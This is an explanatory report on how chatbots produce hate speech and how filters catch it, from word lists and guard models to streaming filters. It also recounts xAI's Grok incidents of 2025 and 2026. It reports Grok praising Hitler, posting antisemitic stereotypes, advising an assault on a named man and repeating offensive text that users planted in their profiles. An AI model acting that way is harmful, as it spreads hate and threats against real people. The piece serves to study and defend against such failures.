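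A hate speech filter would probably have passed many of these replies. The one about the baseball player called the genocide claim "highly debated" and mentioned both sides, without using a slur or attacking anyone. The prompts were harmless too. The failure came earlier, when someone changed the instructions without review. Even a short test on ordinary questions would have exposed the problem, since an answer about South African farmers clearly doesn't belong with a question about baseball.

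xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team for bad answers "not caught by automated systems". The same month, Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

### The July 2025 incident

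In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. xAI then rewrote Grok's instructions. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that operators like rewriting instructions because it changes a chatbot's behavior quickly, without retraining the model. The timeline below draws on xAI's statements, NPR's reporting and *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, a Wall Street Journal article by Saeedy (2025).

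| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 4 | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly". |
| July 6 | xAI adds a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated. |
| July 7, about 11 p.m. Pacific | A software update brings retired instructions back into the bot that replies on X. |
| July 8, morning | xAI notices "undesired responses" and begins to investigate. |
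| July 8, daytime | Grok praises Hitler, calls itself "MechaHitler" and posts antisemitic stereotypes. X starts deleting posts. |
| July 8, about 3 p.m. Pacific | The update has been live for 16 hours. Grok stops posting text, and later images as well. |
| July 8, night | xAI removes the July 6 line and says it has acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". |
| July 9 | Musk says Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". |
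| July 12 | xAI apologizes, explains the cause and switches the account back on. |

The 3 p.m. entry is the time xAI gave for the update plus 16 hours. If xAI noticed the problem in the morning, California time, the bot kept posting for at least three more hours.

The best-known thread began with a screenshot of a woman. Grok claimed she owned an X account with the surname Steinberg and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods. It then commented on the surname, "Every damn time, as they say". When users asked what that meant, Grok replied that the name was Ashkenazi Jewish and listed stereotypes about Jews. NPR found what seemed to be the video behind the screenshot on TikTok, from as early as 2021, and the X account appeared to have nothing to do with the woman.

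Another user asked Grok which 20th-century figure was best suited to deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, and it named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts got Grok to recommend a second Holocaust. It also gave users advice on breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota attorney, and assaulting him. Stancil counted "hundreds and hundreds" of such posts. These were threats against an individual rather than hate speech, but Grok posted them publicly on the same day. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

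### xAI's explanation and its critics

xAI blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", not the language model itself, in an apology reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*. The update added old instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which cause a problem. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three lines xAI identified. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the "tone, context and language" of the post. The third told it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the original post already said.

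These lines could lead Grok to answer a hateful thread with a hateful reply. When a user tagged Grok, the model read the earlier posts together with its instructions. If those posts were antisemitic, matching their tone and being engaging without repetition meant writing something new that was also antisemitic. xAI said the lines led Grok to follow earlier posts instead of responding responsibly or refusing, and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

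Grok's own reply then became part of the thread and could influence its next reply. xAI did not mention this in its explanation, but it would fit the pattern CBS News reported, in which Grok wrote several times that it had misidentified "Steinberg", then returned to antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation.

The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified". He wrote that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok introduced the antisemitism itself, with no earlier bigoted posts in the thread, and continued even though several users objected. Musk's remark about compliance fits the cases where users asked for praise of Hitler, but it cannot explain this one.

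Johnston's example is also evidence against the idea that Grok only copied the thread it was replying to. But xAI said more broadly that the update left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", which could include posts from other threads. Users quoted by CBS News thought Grok was drawing on far-right troll accounts. xAI could settle the question by publishing the model's input for the disputed replies.

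News reports at the time blamed the July 6 line about politically incorrect claims. xAI did not include that line among the instructions it blamed, although it removed the line on the night of July 8. The timing supports xAI's account to some extent, because the line had been in place for more than a day before the worst posts appeared. xAI also restored the line on July 15 without an immediate repeat. By then, though, it had rebuilt the system and released a new model, Grok 4, so the comparison is weak. The July 6 line and the instructions xAI blamed may well have reinforced each other, since both encouraged Grok to offend.

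The model was also part of the cause, because instructions can only bring out text that a model is able to write and does not refuse to write. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that companies first train these models on unfiltered online data, and that the models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". The effects of an instruction are therefore hard to predict. The Decoder, summarizing tests by the New York Times, reports that by July 11 xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, while its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Testing the three old instructions on other companies' models would show how much of the July failure came from Grok's training.

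### What is known about the filters

xAI has disclosed little about the checks between Grok's model and the public. Its May statement referred to "automated systems" that catch some bad answers, without describing them. In July, it said that it had acted to ban hate speech before posting "since being made aware of the content". The record also shows that hateful replies appeared on X, and that X deleted many of them afterward.

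Grok may have had no hate speech filter on its public replies before July 8, but this is unproven. xAI might have had a filter with a very high threshold, or one that the update bypassed. A filter could easily miss "Every damn time", which is implicit hate. But another reply described rounding people up and sending them to "camps and worse", and called the method effective. An ordinary output filter should have flagged a post that explicit, and Grok published many explicit posts that day. A missing or disabled filter therefore seems more likely than one that was working but weak.

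An input filter would have helped less. It could have stopped some of the requests from neo-Nazi accounts, but a question about who is in a picture contains nothing hateful to detect. Screening the other posts before the model read them might have removed some of the material that Grok imitated. xAI's public statements don't show whether it did this.

Publishing the system prompt did not expose the problem either. Reporters comparing the versions on GitHub found the July 6 line, but the three lines that xAI blamed seem to have become public only with its apology. Outsiders can rely on a published prompt to find such problems only if it contains every instruction the model receives.

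### Why public posts leave less time for correction

A hateful reply in a private chat has one reader at first. That person may be hurt or share a screenshot, as Luda's users did, but the provider has some chance to correct the fault before others see it. A reply on X is public immediately, and strangers can copy it and model their own requests on it. On July 8, Andrew Torba, founder of Gab, a social network known for extremist content, drew attention to Grok's posts by writing "Incredible things are happening". The question that led Grok to name Hitler appeared in the comments under Torba's post.

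xAI treated the two settings differently during the shutdown. It froze Grok's public account, but users could still talk to the chatbot on a private tab, according to Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

Most of Grok's public replies get modest attention. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok between March and early October 2025. Excluding the first post in each thread, Grok's posts averaged 39 likes and 2.6 replies, compared with 55 likes and 4.5 replies for people's posts. These averages are a poor guide to the reach of the most shocking posts, which both journalists and extremists spread.

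The same study found Grok fairly resistant to direct abuse, but users could get toxic replies without an elaborate jailbreak by asking it to adopt a persona or match a tone. The collection period includes July 8, when Grok's instructions required it to match the tone of posts, so some of the examples may come from that day.

Posting replies publicly has advantages for a provider. Nobody needs to watch the reply appear word by word, so the provider can wait until it is complete and check it together with the thread before posting it. Failures are also easier to notice. Tay and the faulty Grok update were each live for 16 hours, while Luda, whose conversations were private, stayed online for about three weeks.

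Deleting a public post does not remove the copies. X took down some of Grok's posts several hours after they appeared, according to AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025), but by then "MechaHitler" had become a meme. When users later asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and picked up posts about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", according to a July 15 xAI statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The first failure had supplied the hateful context for the second, through search results instead of a thread.

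xAI responded with more instructions. The new prompt told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity or preferences, and to avoid searching for them. This addressed questions about Grok itself but left it open to misleading or hateful material on other subjects.

In August 2026, users got Grok to publicly repeat offensive text by placing it in their own X profiles, including a call to assassinate Musk and a baseless accusation of a sexual crime, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026). The posts did not attack anyone's identity, so a filter limited to hate speech might have passed them. The weakness resembled the one xAI had described 13 months earlier, because Grok again read text written by strangers and published it as its own reply. A filter for threats should have stopped the assassination call, whatever its source.

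## How does a filter decide that a text is hateful?

OpenAI and the makers of several open filters have published much more than xAI about how their filters work. The designs range from lists of banned words to language models that take a written policy as input and output a verdict with reasons. A filter is only one of several layers of protection in a product.

### The layers around a chatbot

A provider can act against hate speech in five places.

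| Layer | What it acts on | What the provider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output | Make the model less likely to write hate speech in any product |
| Operator instructions | The text the model reads before each conversation | Adjust the model's behavior in one product |
| Input filter | The prompt, and sometimes the context | Stop a request or mark it as suspicious |
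| Output filter | The response, ideally together with the prompt | Stop or replace a response |
| Account-level review | A user's record over many conversations | Warn, restrict or ban the user |

Safety training and operator instructions change what the model writes. The filters are separate programs that don't change the model, and account-level review deals with the user.

Safety training probably prevents more hate speech than any other measure, judging by the gap between Alpaca and Llama 2 in the conversation logs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company trains its reasoning models on the wording of its safety policies. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and that reasoning can include the relevant rule.

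Without a filter, training does not prevent all unsafe output. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results for two open OpenAI models and two older ones, o4-mini and GPT-4o. All four avoided unsafe output on 99.6% of the prompts in a standard test covering hate, threatening harassment and extremist propaganda. On a harder set, the scores for non-violent hate alone ranged from 83.2% for o4-mini to 90.1% for gpt-oss-20b.

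Retraining a model is also slow and can change more than intended. Stanusch and colleagues describe how Google adjusted its Gemini chatbot to show diverse people in images whatever the prompt, after which it drew a Black woman when users asked for a pope or a Nazi officer. Operators can rewrite a model's instructions in minutes, but the results are hard to predict, as they were with Grok in July 2025.

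Adding or replacing a filter is easier than aligning the model itself. According to *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), alignment requires human judgments and complex training, whereas external guard models check prompts and responses without altering the chatbot. A company can therefore put its own filter around a model it licensed from somebody else.

### Word lists

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a wedding toast, and the draft includes the line "Dutch people never buy a round." This is a mild national stereotype that only some products would allow.

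The simplest filter compares the text with a list of banned words and returns any matches. The toast contains no slur, so it passes. Adding "Dutch" to the list would catch the toast, but it would also flag every request for a Dutch recipe.

A list also flags a word however people use it. One test message in OpenAI's developer guide comes from someone who would "kill for" a cup of coffee. The company's moderation endpoint passes it, but a list containing "kill" would flag it. Zeng and colleagues had the same problem with their list of identity-related insults. Users can also get around a list by changing a letter in a word.

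Lists remain useful because they take almost no computing power to run, and anyone can see which word caused a match. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends fixed rules for clear cases such as exact keywords, but warns that they handle satire and coded language poorly. A provider might block a known extremist slogan automatically but examine most other matches more closely before deciding.

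### Trained classifiers and moderation endpoints

A trained classifier learns from examples. People label thousands of texts as hateful or acceptable, and a training program adjusts the classifier's weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. To score a new text, the classifier splits it into tokens, converts them to numbers and combines these into one value, *z*. The logistic function then turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

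score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A *z* of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and larger values give higher scores. If the toast produced a *z* of −0.32, its score would be 0.42.

During training, a common penalty for a text that people labeled hateful is −ln(score). The penalty is 0.87 for a score of 0.42 but only 0.11 for a score of 0.9, so the program changes the weights to push the score up. For an acceptable text, the penalty is −ln(1 − score), which pushes the score down. If the training data contained many jokes like the toast, and people had labeled half of them hateful, the classifier would tend to give such jokes a middling score.

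The classifier learns from labeled examples and is never given the written policy. OpenAI describes it as inferring the rule from similarities among the texts labeled unsafe and their differences from the safe ones. It can't identify which rule justifies a score, and a provider that changes its policy has to relabel examples and retrain the classifier.

A moderation endpoint runs a classifier like this and returns a separate score for each category. For the toast, it might return 0.42 for hate, 0.15 for harassment and almost nothing for self-harm. The developer can set a different threshold for each category. OpenAI advises developers to choose thresholds by testing them on their own labeled examples and counting the errors of each kind.

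### Guard models

Guard models, which usually have billions of weights, read a conversation and write a verdict. Meta's Llama Guard series introduced the approach in 2023. The model receives a prompt that lists the forbidden categories, followed by the user's message and, for an output check, the chatbot's reply. It then writes "safe", or "unsafe" and the name of the category. Because the model can read both sides of the exchange, it may recognize that "Yes, that's right" endorses a hateful question.

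Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes in several sizes, including one with 8 billion, and adds a third verdict, "controversial", for texts that count as unsafe under some policies but not others. The toast might well get this label, and the provider would then decide whether to block it. A homework helper for children could block controversial text, and a comedy-writing tool could let it through. The extra label complicates tests, because researchers who need a yes-or-no answer must decide whether "controversial" counts as unsafe.

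Sources disagree about how far a deployer can change these models' definitions. OpenAI groups Llama Guard with "prebaked" models that have fixed categories, while *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) says that whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition. Both are partly right, because a deployer can edit the categories in the prompt, but the model was trained on particular categories and may not follow new wording reliably.

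All of these designs can check a complete text. Other filters check a response token by token while the chatbot is writing it.

### Models that reason over the deployer's policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 to apply policies that the deployer writes. It comes in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights, and anyone can download it. The model takes the policy and the text to classify as inputs. It generates reasoning about how the rules apply, then returns a verdict in the format the policy specifies, from a single digit to a record with the rule number and a short rationale. In OpenAI's sample record for hate speech, the rationale is "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing."

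OpenAI trained an internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. The policy stays outside the model's weights, so a deployer can change a sentence in the policy and apply the new rule immediately.

The table follows the toast through a score-based filter and a policy-based one. The score and verdicts are invented.

| Filter | Setting | Result for "Dutch people never buy a round" |
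|---|---|---|
| Score-based | Flag scores of 0.5 or higher | Passes, because its score is 0.42 |
| Score-based | Flag scores of 0.4 or higher | Flagged, with no reason beyond the score |
| Policy-based | "Flag any negative generalization about a nationality, including jokes." | Flagged, because it calls Dutch people stingy |
| Policy-based | "Flag negative generalizations about a nationality only if they express contempt or urge unequal treatment." | Passes, because it does neither |

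Lowering the threshold affects every text with a score between 0.4 and 0.5, which could include a complaint from a Dutch guest who quotes the joke. The policy sentence, if the model follows it correctly, changes only the treatment of jokes and other generalizations about nationality. But the model may misread the sentence or apply it too widely. A deployer can look for such mistakes by running the revised policy on old messages before using it, as OpenAI suggests.

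The same guide recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, descriptions of what does and doesn't break the rules, and borderline examples. Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly a page, work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. Words such as "generally" and "usually" cause confusion, and adding more policies to one request slightly lowers accuracy.

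The guide's sample policy on spam gives each text two labels, one for what it depicts and one for what the user requests. This would work well for hate speech. "Write ten cruel jokes about the Dutch" requests hateful text but contains very little of it, while "My colleague sent me this joke. Is it offensive?" may contain hateful text but doesn't ask for more.

The deployer also has to supply enough of the conversation. *CourtGuard* (2026), which compared gpt-oss-safeguard with other guard systems, put the safety policies in one block and both the user's prompt and the chatbot's response in another.

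Many small companies lack the skill to write a good policy, so ready-made policies may matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. A company that adopts somebody else's policy also adopts its definition of hate, though the company can read and edit the text.

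### Does a written definition help?

A filter that reads a policy is useful only if the policy improves its decisions. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) tested this on eight open models in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*. Their figures cover only hate speech, but they come from tweets rather than chatbot conversations. People had labeled 1,953 of the 11,315 tweets (17%) antisemitic under the definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body.

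The researchers gave the models progressively more help:

- **No definition.** The model relied on what it already knew about antisemitism.
- **The definition alone.** Most models did slightly worse or no better. Only one, QwQ 32B, improved, by 0.03 in F1.
- **The definition with examples.** The IHRA's own examples improved most models but made two worse.
- **Guided steps.** The prompt also told the model to look for sarcasm, coded language and quotation, ask whether the author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, compare the post with the definition, and judge the author's attitude to Jewish people. Every model improved.

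The definition may have added little because most models already knew it. When asked to define antisemitism, five of the eight referred to the IHRA. The guided steps, by contrast, gave the models instructions for reading a post. Removing the steps on sarcasm and quotation, on awareness and on the author's attitude hurt performance the most, while removing the step that compared the post with the definition may have helped most models. The useful steps largely deal with the difference between using hateful language and mentioning it, which the short definition does not explain.

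Llama 3.1 70B with the guided steps had the best result, an F1 of 0.66. A filter that flagged every tweet would have scored 0.29. The researchers ran the model 30 times on each tweet and took the majority verdict, which would be far too slow and expensive for most live chats. The repetition may not be necessary, because on an earlier version of the data with 6,941 tweets, the model scored 0.72 with one run and 0.73 with 30. A version of GPT-3.5 that other researchers had trained on about 22,000 labeled texts had scored 0.70 on those tweets, so careful instructions worked about as well as specialized training.

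Patel and colleagues also examined 260 tweets that all eight models had misclassified. Offensive language or stereotypes misled the models in 28% of cases, mostly into false alarms. Quotations and news reports accounted for 25% and included most of the antisemitism the models missed. Large language models can also make the same mistake as a word list, as when they flagged a tweet in which a typing error turned "likes" into a slur, and a fan's post about the baseball player Kiké Hernández.

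Two features of the data may have made the models look worse than they are. The people who labeled the tweets could open attached pictures and links, but the models saw only text. The IHRA definition is also contested, particularly its examples about Israel, and some posts counted as errors were ones on which reasonable readers would disagree. However, the results may also flatter the models, because they often failed to give a usable answer (Gemma 12B failed on about 15% of posts) and the researchers left those tweets out of several comparisons. A real filter has to handle such tweets somehow, and either blocking or passing them all would cause more mistakes.

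Unlike the eight models, gpt-oss-safeguard was trained specifically to apply policies. It might therefore make better use of a definition, but OpenAI's published tests do not report results for hate separately. The model slightly outperformed much larger models on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data, which covers several kinds of harm, and was slightly behind them on ToxicChat, a set of user messages to a chatbot.

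### Speed, cost and explanations

A large guard model is slow partly because it generates its answer one token at a time. Two systems from 2026 avoid this by returning to the older classifier design, using encoders that read the whole text at once and calculate all their scores in a single pass.

In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) built an encoder with 0.3 billion weights, a fortieth the size of Llama Guard 4. It takes the label names and the text as input and scores the text for each of 14 harm categories, including hate and discrimination. It can also detect jailbreaks and refusals in the same pass. In its main tests, a prompt counts as unsafe if the general safety check flags it or the system assigns it any harm category.

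Across five sets of prompts, GLiGuard averaged an F1 of 87.7 out of 100, compared with 88.7 for Qwen3Guard and 82.5 for Llama Guard 4. On responses, GLiGuard averaged 82.7, compared with 84.1 for Qwen3Guard and 70.8 for Llama Guard 4. GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds to check a short text, while Qwen3Guard took 426.

In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) trained a family of similar encoders and compared them with other systems on 12 datasets. The table shows the average F1 and the typical time to check a text of 1,024 tokens.

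| System | Average F1 | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opir-edge (smallest version) | 0.624 | 9 |
| Opir-multitask-large | 0.805 | 26 |
| GLiGuard | 0.691 | 29 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion weights) | 0.746 | 91 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, from Nvidia | 0.806 | 98 |
| WildGuard | 0.765 | 243 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.790 | 309 |

These averages, like GLiGuard's, cover all kinds of harm. Neither paper reports an F1 score for hate alone, and a system could detect requests for weapons well but hate poorly.

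Each team's model also did better in that team's own tests. GLiGuard came within about a point of Qwen3Guard in its developers' comparison but fell five points behind in Opir's. Opir was trained on parts of the Aegis and WildGuard collections, which supplied four of the 12 test sets. Without those four, the larger Opir model would average 0.758 and Nemotron 0.789, so Opir nearly tied for first place partly because it was trained on data from the same collections.

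The speed advantage depends on how testers run the larger models. On a text of 1,024 tokens, Zaratiana and colleagues, the GLiGuard team, measured 486 milliseconds for Qwen3Guard using a standard research library. Stepanov and Smechov, the Opir team, measured 91 milliseconds using vLLM, software designed to serve language models quickly. With vLLM, GLiGuard's advantage over Qwen3Guard at that length shrinks from nearly seven times to about three. The Opir team did not record its hardware, so differences between machines may also have contributed.

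Even a threefold difference in speed matters at scale. A service that checks 100 million texts a day handles about 1,160 a second on average. If every text had 1,024 tokens, this would take 18 copies of Qwen3Guard but only three of Opir-edge at the rates in Opir's tests. Checking both prompts and responses would roughly double the number of copies needed. But Opir-edge, the smallest model, is much less accurate and performed very badly on some test sets.

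Reasoning over a policy takes even more computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing power in some recent launches. To reduce this in areas such as biology and self-harm, it first runs small, fast classifiers that flag any text that might be relevant, and sends only those texts to its reasoning model, Safety Reasoner. Sometimes Safety Reasoner runs in the background, and the company intervenes later if the model finds something unsafe.

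A two-stage filter can save a lot of compute. If the slow model uses 100 times as much compute per text as the fast one, and the fast one passes on 2% of texts, the average per text is 1 + 0.02 × 100, or three times the fast model's compute instead of 100 times. But hateful texts that the fast model misses never reach the slow one. If the fast model catches 90% of hateful texts and the slow one confirms 90% of those, the system catches only 81%. The missed texts would probably be mostly implicit hate, where reasoning should help most.

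Faster filters explain less about their decisions. Opir can return a specific label, since its 996 categories include seven for hate, such as dehumanization and discriminatory stereotypes. That is more helpful than a bare score, but it doesn't explain how the label fits the text. GLiGuard flagged "What is your least favorite part about family gatherings?" as hate and discrimination, and its output would give a developer no reason for the flag. A model that writes a rationale gives a moderator something to check, but the rationale can be wrong or incomplete. Patel and colleagues cite earlier research that found such explanations often unhelpful and untrustworthy.

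Encoders are fairly adaptable too, because they read their labels along with the text. A deployer can give Opir a new label without retraining it, although a label of a few words cannot express all the exceptions in a page-long policy. OpenAI itself suggests that a dedicated classifier may be better for a provider with a stable definition and plenty of examples. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. That model suits providers whose rules change often or who have few examples.

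### Images and video

An image or video generator needs one check on the written request and another on the output, because either can be hateful without the other. A request for "a greedy banker" mentions no identity group, but the generator may draw an antisemitic caricature. If a user asks for a mascot for a whites-only club, the generator may produce a harmless cartoon bear, and a check on the output alone would miss the mascot's purpose.

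Any text filter can check a written request for an image or video. To check the output, OpenAI used Safety Reasoner with its image generator and its video generator, Sora 2, evaluating the output in steps so that it could block unsafe material in real time. Video is harder to judge than a still image because its meaning can depend on movement and sound. A single frame of a raised arm might come from a friendly wave or a Nazi salute.

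The tools that OpenAI offers to other developers are less suited to hateful pictures. The moderation endpoint accepts images, but its hate category works only on text, even though OpenAI's guide lists hate among the categories that make an image inappropriate. A developer who relied on that category would let every hateful picture through unless another category, such as violence, caught it. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are also text-only, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). A developer could have another model describe the picture and then check the description, but the description might leave out the detail that makes the picture hateful.

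A picture and a caption can also be hateful only in combination. An example is a photograph of a Roma family walking into a shop, captioned "Time to count the stock." Together they suggest that Roma people steal, though the photograph alone is an ordinary street scene and the caption would suit a picture of a warehouse. A text filter would pass the caption, an image filter would pass the photograph, and adding their two low scores would not reveal the insult. To detect it, a filter has to interpret both together and recognize the stereotype.

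Large models that accept text and images can try to detect hateful memes, but their own safeguards may get in the way. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) tested an OpenAI model on hateful memes and describes a "multimodal-to-unimodal bottleneck", in which a safety filter reacts to the text or the picture alone before the model can judge them together. The model refused to answer for some memes, and the researchers counted each refusal as a verdict of "hateful" with a confidence of 0.9, which let them score all 487 memes in the final evaluation. But a moderator can learn very little from a refusal, because it may mean that the meme is hateful or only that it contains a word or symbol that the filter blocks.

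### The end of Perspective

Perspective, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, did more than any other classifier to make toxicity scores a standard tool. It will close on December 31, 2026. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool and a change in Jigsaw's priorities. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service.

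At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. It was free, fast and available in 18 languages, and publishers such as the New York Times used it to moderate comments. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 tested it against other detectors and 18 criticized it. The other 140 used it as a measuring tool: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter the text on which models train.

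The review describes several problems that affected those results:

- **The score is hard to interpret.** Jigsaw normalized scores on data that was half toxic, which is unlike any real discussion. Researchers then chose their own thresholds, often without reporting them. A common choice was 0.7, while Si and colleagues used 0.5 in their chatbot tests.
- **The model changed without clear notice.** When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. The change also altered the ranking of 37 language models in a public benchmark.
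- **It read only the beginning of a text.** Perspective scored the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation. Replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M averaged 215 tokens, or somewhere around 850 English characters, so Perspective would have ignored roughly the last 40% of a reply that long.
- **Researchers used it to measure the wrong thing.** Some papers used the toxicity score for hate, political incivility or AI safety without acknowledging the difference. On tweets by members of Congress, its best F1 for political incivility was 0.33.

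Some developers used Perspective to filter their training data and later to grade the finished model, which made these errors harder to notice. If Perspective wrongly treated a community's dialect as toxic, the training data would contain less of that dialect, and the final test could not reveal the loss. Politely worded hate that Perspective missed would stay in the training data, and the model could repeat it without lowering its grade.

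Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern their own instruments, with fixed versions, documented labels and funding from several institutions. They base their argument on existing studies and do not test a replacement. They acknowledge that Perspective's flaws are unusually well known because Jigsaw published more about it than most competitors do about theirs.

The obvious substitutes have similar weaknesses. Detoxify, the main open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's own competitions. OpenAI's endpoint is free, but developers usually call it by a name that always points to the latest model, so its scores can change too. A downloaded guard model will not change, but its results also depend on the prompt, which researchers seldom record carefully. A practical approach for research on hate would be to save a copy of an open model, publish the exact prompt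 and threshold, and have people label a sample of the results.

Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections. Researchers can run a new detector on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. But they won't be able to score a new chatbot's replies with Perspective, so they'll need a different detector to repeat the BlenderBot experiments on a 2027 model.

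## How can a hateful reply be stopped while it is being written?

A streaming filter scores a reply token by token as the chatbot writes it, so the application can stop the reply partway through. Two open examples are Qwen3Guard-Stream, which Alibaba released in 2025, and HaloGuard 2.0, which the US company Astroware released in 2026. Their developers tested them on all kinds of harm together. The method is less suited to hate speech than to, say, instructions for making a weapon.

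### The timing problem

Most filters check a complete text. At 20 tokens a second, a chatbot takes eight seconds to write a 160-token reply. If the application shows each word immediately, the user may have read a hateful reply before the filter has checked it. If the application holds the reply back, the user waits eight seconds to see any of it. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes this choice between showing harmful text and delaying all text.

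One workaround is to run a full-text filter repeatedly on the unfinished reply, but the filter rereads everything each time. Checking a 320-token reply every 32 tokens means processing 1,760 tokens, more than five times the length of the reply. Li and colleagues point out that the filter is also less accurate on unfinished replies, because it was trained on complete texts and treats each fragment as if it were finished.

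Fragments are also ambiguous. "People say that immigrants from there are" might continue with an insult or with "criminals, but the figures show otherwise". Unlike a full-text filter, a streaming filter can therefore stop a reply that would have turned out fine, or recognize a hateful one only after the user has read the worst of it.

### How the filter scores each token

After each token, a language model computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarizes the text so far. A chatbot uses its hidden state to predict the next token. A streaming filter is usually a second, smaller language model that reads the conversation as it is written and uses its own hidden state to estimate the probability that the reply so far is unsafe.

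*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) scores a reply as it is being written, using one small added layer. After each token, the layer calculates two weighted sums of the 1,024 numbers in the hidden state, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe". The logistic function then turns the difference between the two sums into a probability.

The filter keeps its earlier calculations, so each new token takes only one more step. It scores only the reply but uses the prompt as context, which it needs to interpret a reply such as "Yes, that's right".

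Qwen3Guard-Stream works similarly but adds two parts, one for the prompt and one for the reply. Each part gives probabilities for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe" and names a category of harm. The model comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, while HaloGuard 2.0 has 0.8 billion.

### Marking where the harm begins

To train such a filter, developers need to know where each harmful reply turns harmful. People usually label whole replies, and they often disagree when asked to pick the exact token. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, automated the job in three steps:

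1. They cut a harmful reply after each token and had several language models write different endings for it.
2. The full-text version of Qwen3Guard judged the results. If it called at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, that cut became a candidate.
3. A larger model judged the fragment alone, without guessing what came next. This step removed harmless fragments that the models had simply tended to continue badly.

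The first token to pass both tests marks the boundary. Training treats everything before it as safe and everything from it onward as harmful. To check the result, people marked the first harmful sentence in 813 replies, and the filter's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. Overall, the streaming version, which decides before the reply is complete, scored about two points lower on F1 than the full-text version, a modest drop.

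Lenin and colleagues use "onset" to mean the point where a reply becomes harmful. For most of their training data, a judge model quoted the first harmful passage and software located it in the reply. For a later set, they generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began. Mistakes within 16 tokens of the onset counted three to five times as much in training, because those tokens determine when the filter reacts.

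*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes StreamGuard, a filter that learns to forecast whether the finished reply will be harmful. It does not need the exact point where a reply turns harmful.

### When to stop

HaloGuard 2.0 stops a reply as soon as one token has a probability of at least 0.975, or two consecutive tokens each have a probability of at least 0.70. The numbers below are invented.

| Token | Probability that the reply so far is unsafe | Decision |
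|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.72 | Continue, because the previous token was below 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.40 | Continue |
| 4 | 0.71 | Continue, because the previous token was below 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.74 | Stop, because tokens 4 and 5 are both at least 0.70 |

A rule with a single threshold of 0.70 would have stopped the reply at the second token, because of what may have been a meaningless spike. HaloGuard would also have stopped there if the second token's probability had reached 0.98. The decision is final, so lower probabilities later in the reply cannot reverse it.

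Streaming filters need some protection against spikes because they have many chances to be wrong. Suppose one token in 1,000, at random, wrongly crosses the threshold. A harmless reply of 200 tokens would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two such tokens in a row would reduce that chance to about 0.02%. Real errors cluster, so the actual benefit is smaller.

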